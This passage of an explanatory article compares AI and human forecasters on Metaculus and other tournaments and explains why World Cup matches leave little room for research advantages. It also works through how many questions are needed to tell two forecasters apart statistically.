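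The spring result depended partly on how the organisers scored it. The Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, so they would have won clearly if the organisers had counted questions won. But the bots often won by larger margins, and the average scores were almost level.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament in which people and bots compete directly. In August, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished summer edition. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

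Luck matters a lot in a forecasting tournament with few questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a noticeably less accurate forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time over 50 questions.

### Which AI, and which questions

The systems that match elite forecasters are usually more elaborate than ordinary chatbots. Cassi AI and its competitors build software around AI models to manage research and combine forecasts. Metaculus also runs simple bots that give different models the same prompt and a news summary. In spring 2026, only one of these bots reached the top 20, and none reached the top ten.

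Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems. If 1xBet Kazakhstan's users competed against chatbots given a simple prompt, they did not face the AI systems that match superforecasters.

People may still have an advantage on less conventional questions, such as conditional ones. These ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts there told Alexander they thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on them, but they were preparing a new test.

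Human and AI forecasters both have trouble predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, but it solved one in September.

Good Judgment argues that people are also better than AI at recognising when a market is wrong. It cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market put the chance in the low 90s. The cut happened, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064. A single success that Good Judgment chose as its example is also weak evidence.

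### Why football is different

Research can help less in football than on most of these questions. De Neufville describes an AI system that read Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents and another time checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Many human forecasters would not have had time for this, so the system could find information they lacked. Before a World Cup match, thousands of journalists and bettors have already studied the teams. Web search improved the average Brier score in LLM-SoccerArena by only about 4%.

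Waiting for news also helps less in football. On ForecastBench, market prices that were ten days newer had a Brier score about 9% better (0.0767 against 0.0843). In LLM-SoccerArena, models with web search improved by only about 1.5% between the start of a tournament stage and two hours before kick-off. Most of what decides a football match happens after the deadline, whereas over a longer period forecasters can gain an advantage by updating as politicians make announcements and companies publish figures.

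Market prices are also harder to improve on in football. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on their 57 market questions, better than the price's 0.100, but some of those prices may have come from markets with few participants. World Cup odds combine information from a huge number of bettors. None of the four chatbots in Ding and colleagues' study had a better overall Brier score than the market.

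Chance also plays a larger role in World Cup matches than in ForecastBench's market questions. Half of those questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and the displayed prices had a Brier score about two thirds lower than an uninformed guess. For World Cup matches, the betting market's score was only about 30% lower than an even three-way guess.

A 50% forecast can mean that nobody has done the research or that the event is close to a coin toss. Someone unsure whether a company will file for a stock market listing may find a document that nearly settles the question, but no document can show in advance whether a shot will hit the post.

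These differences affect how many questions a contest needs. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of an event, p, and another gives it a probability of q. The first forecaster's average advantage in Brier score is (q − p)². On a single question, luck makes that advantage vary with a standard deviation of 2 × |q − p| × √(p × (1 − p)). For the usual 80% power, the number of questions needed is approximately:

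n = (2.80 × standard deviation / average advantage)²

In a typical close match, the true chance might be 50% and the weaker forecaster's estimate 55%. The better forecaster's average advantage is then 0.0025 per match, with a standard deviation 20 times as large, at 0.05. Separating the two forecasters would take about 3,100 such matches, or 30 World Cups.

On a question where research helps, the better forecaster might know that the chance is 90% while the other says 70%. The average advantage is then 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.12, only three times as large. About 70 such questions would be enough to tell the two forecasters apart.

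Real results show the same contrast. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus needed only 93 questions to show that the Pros were clearly better than the bots. But after 104 World Cup matches, Schröder and colleagues found no significant difference in Brier score between any two of their seven models.

Hit rate makes the problem worse, because a more accurate probability earns nothing when both forecasters pick the same team.
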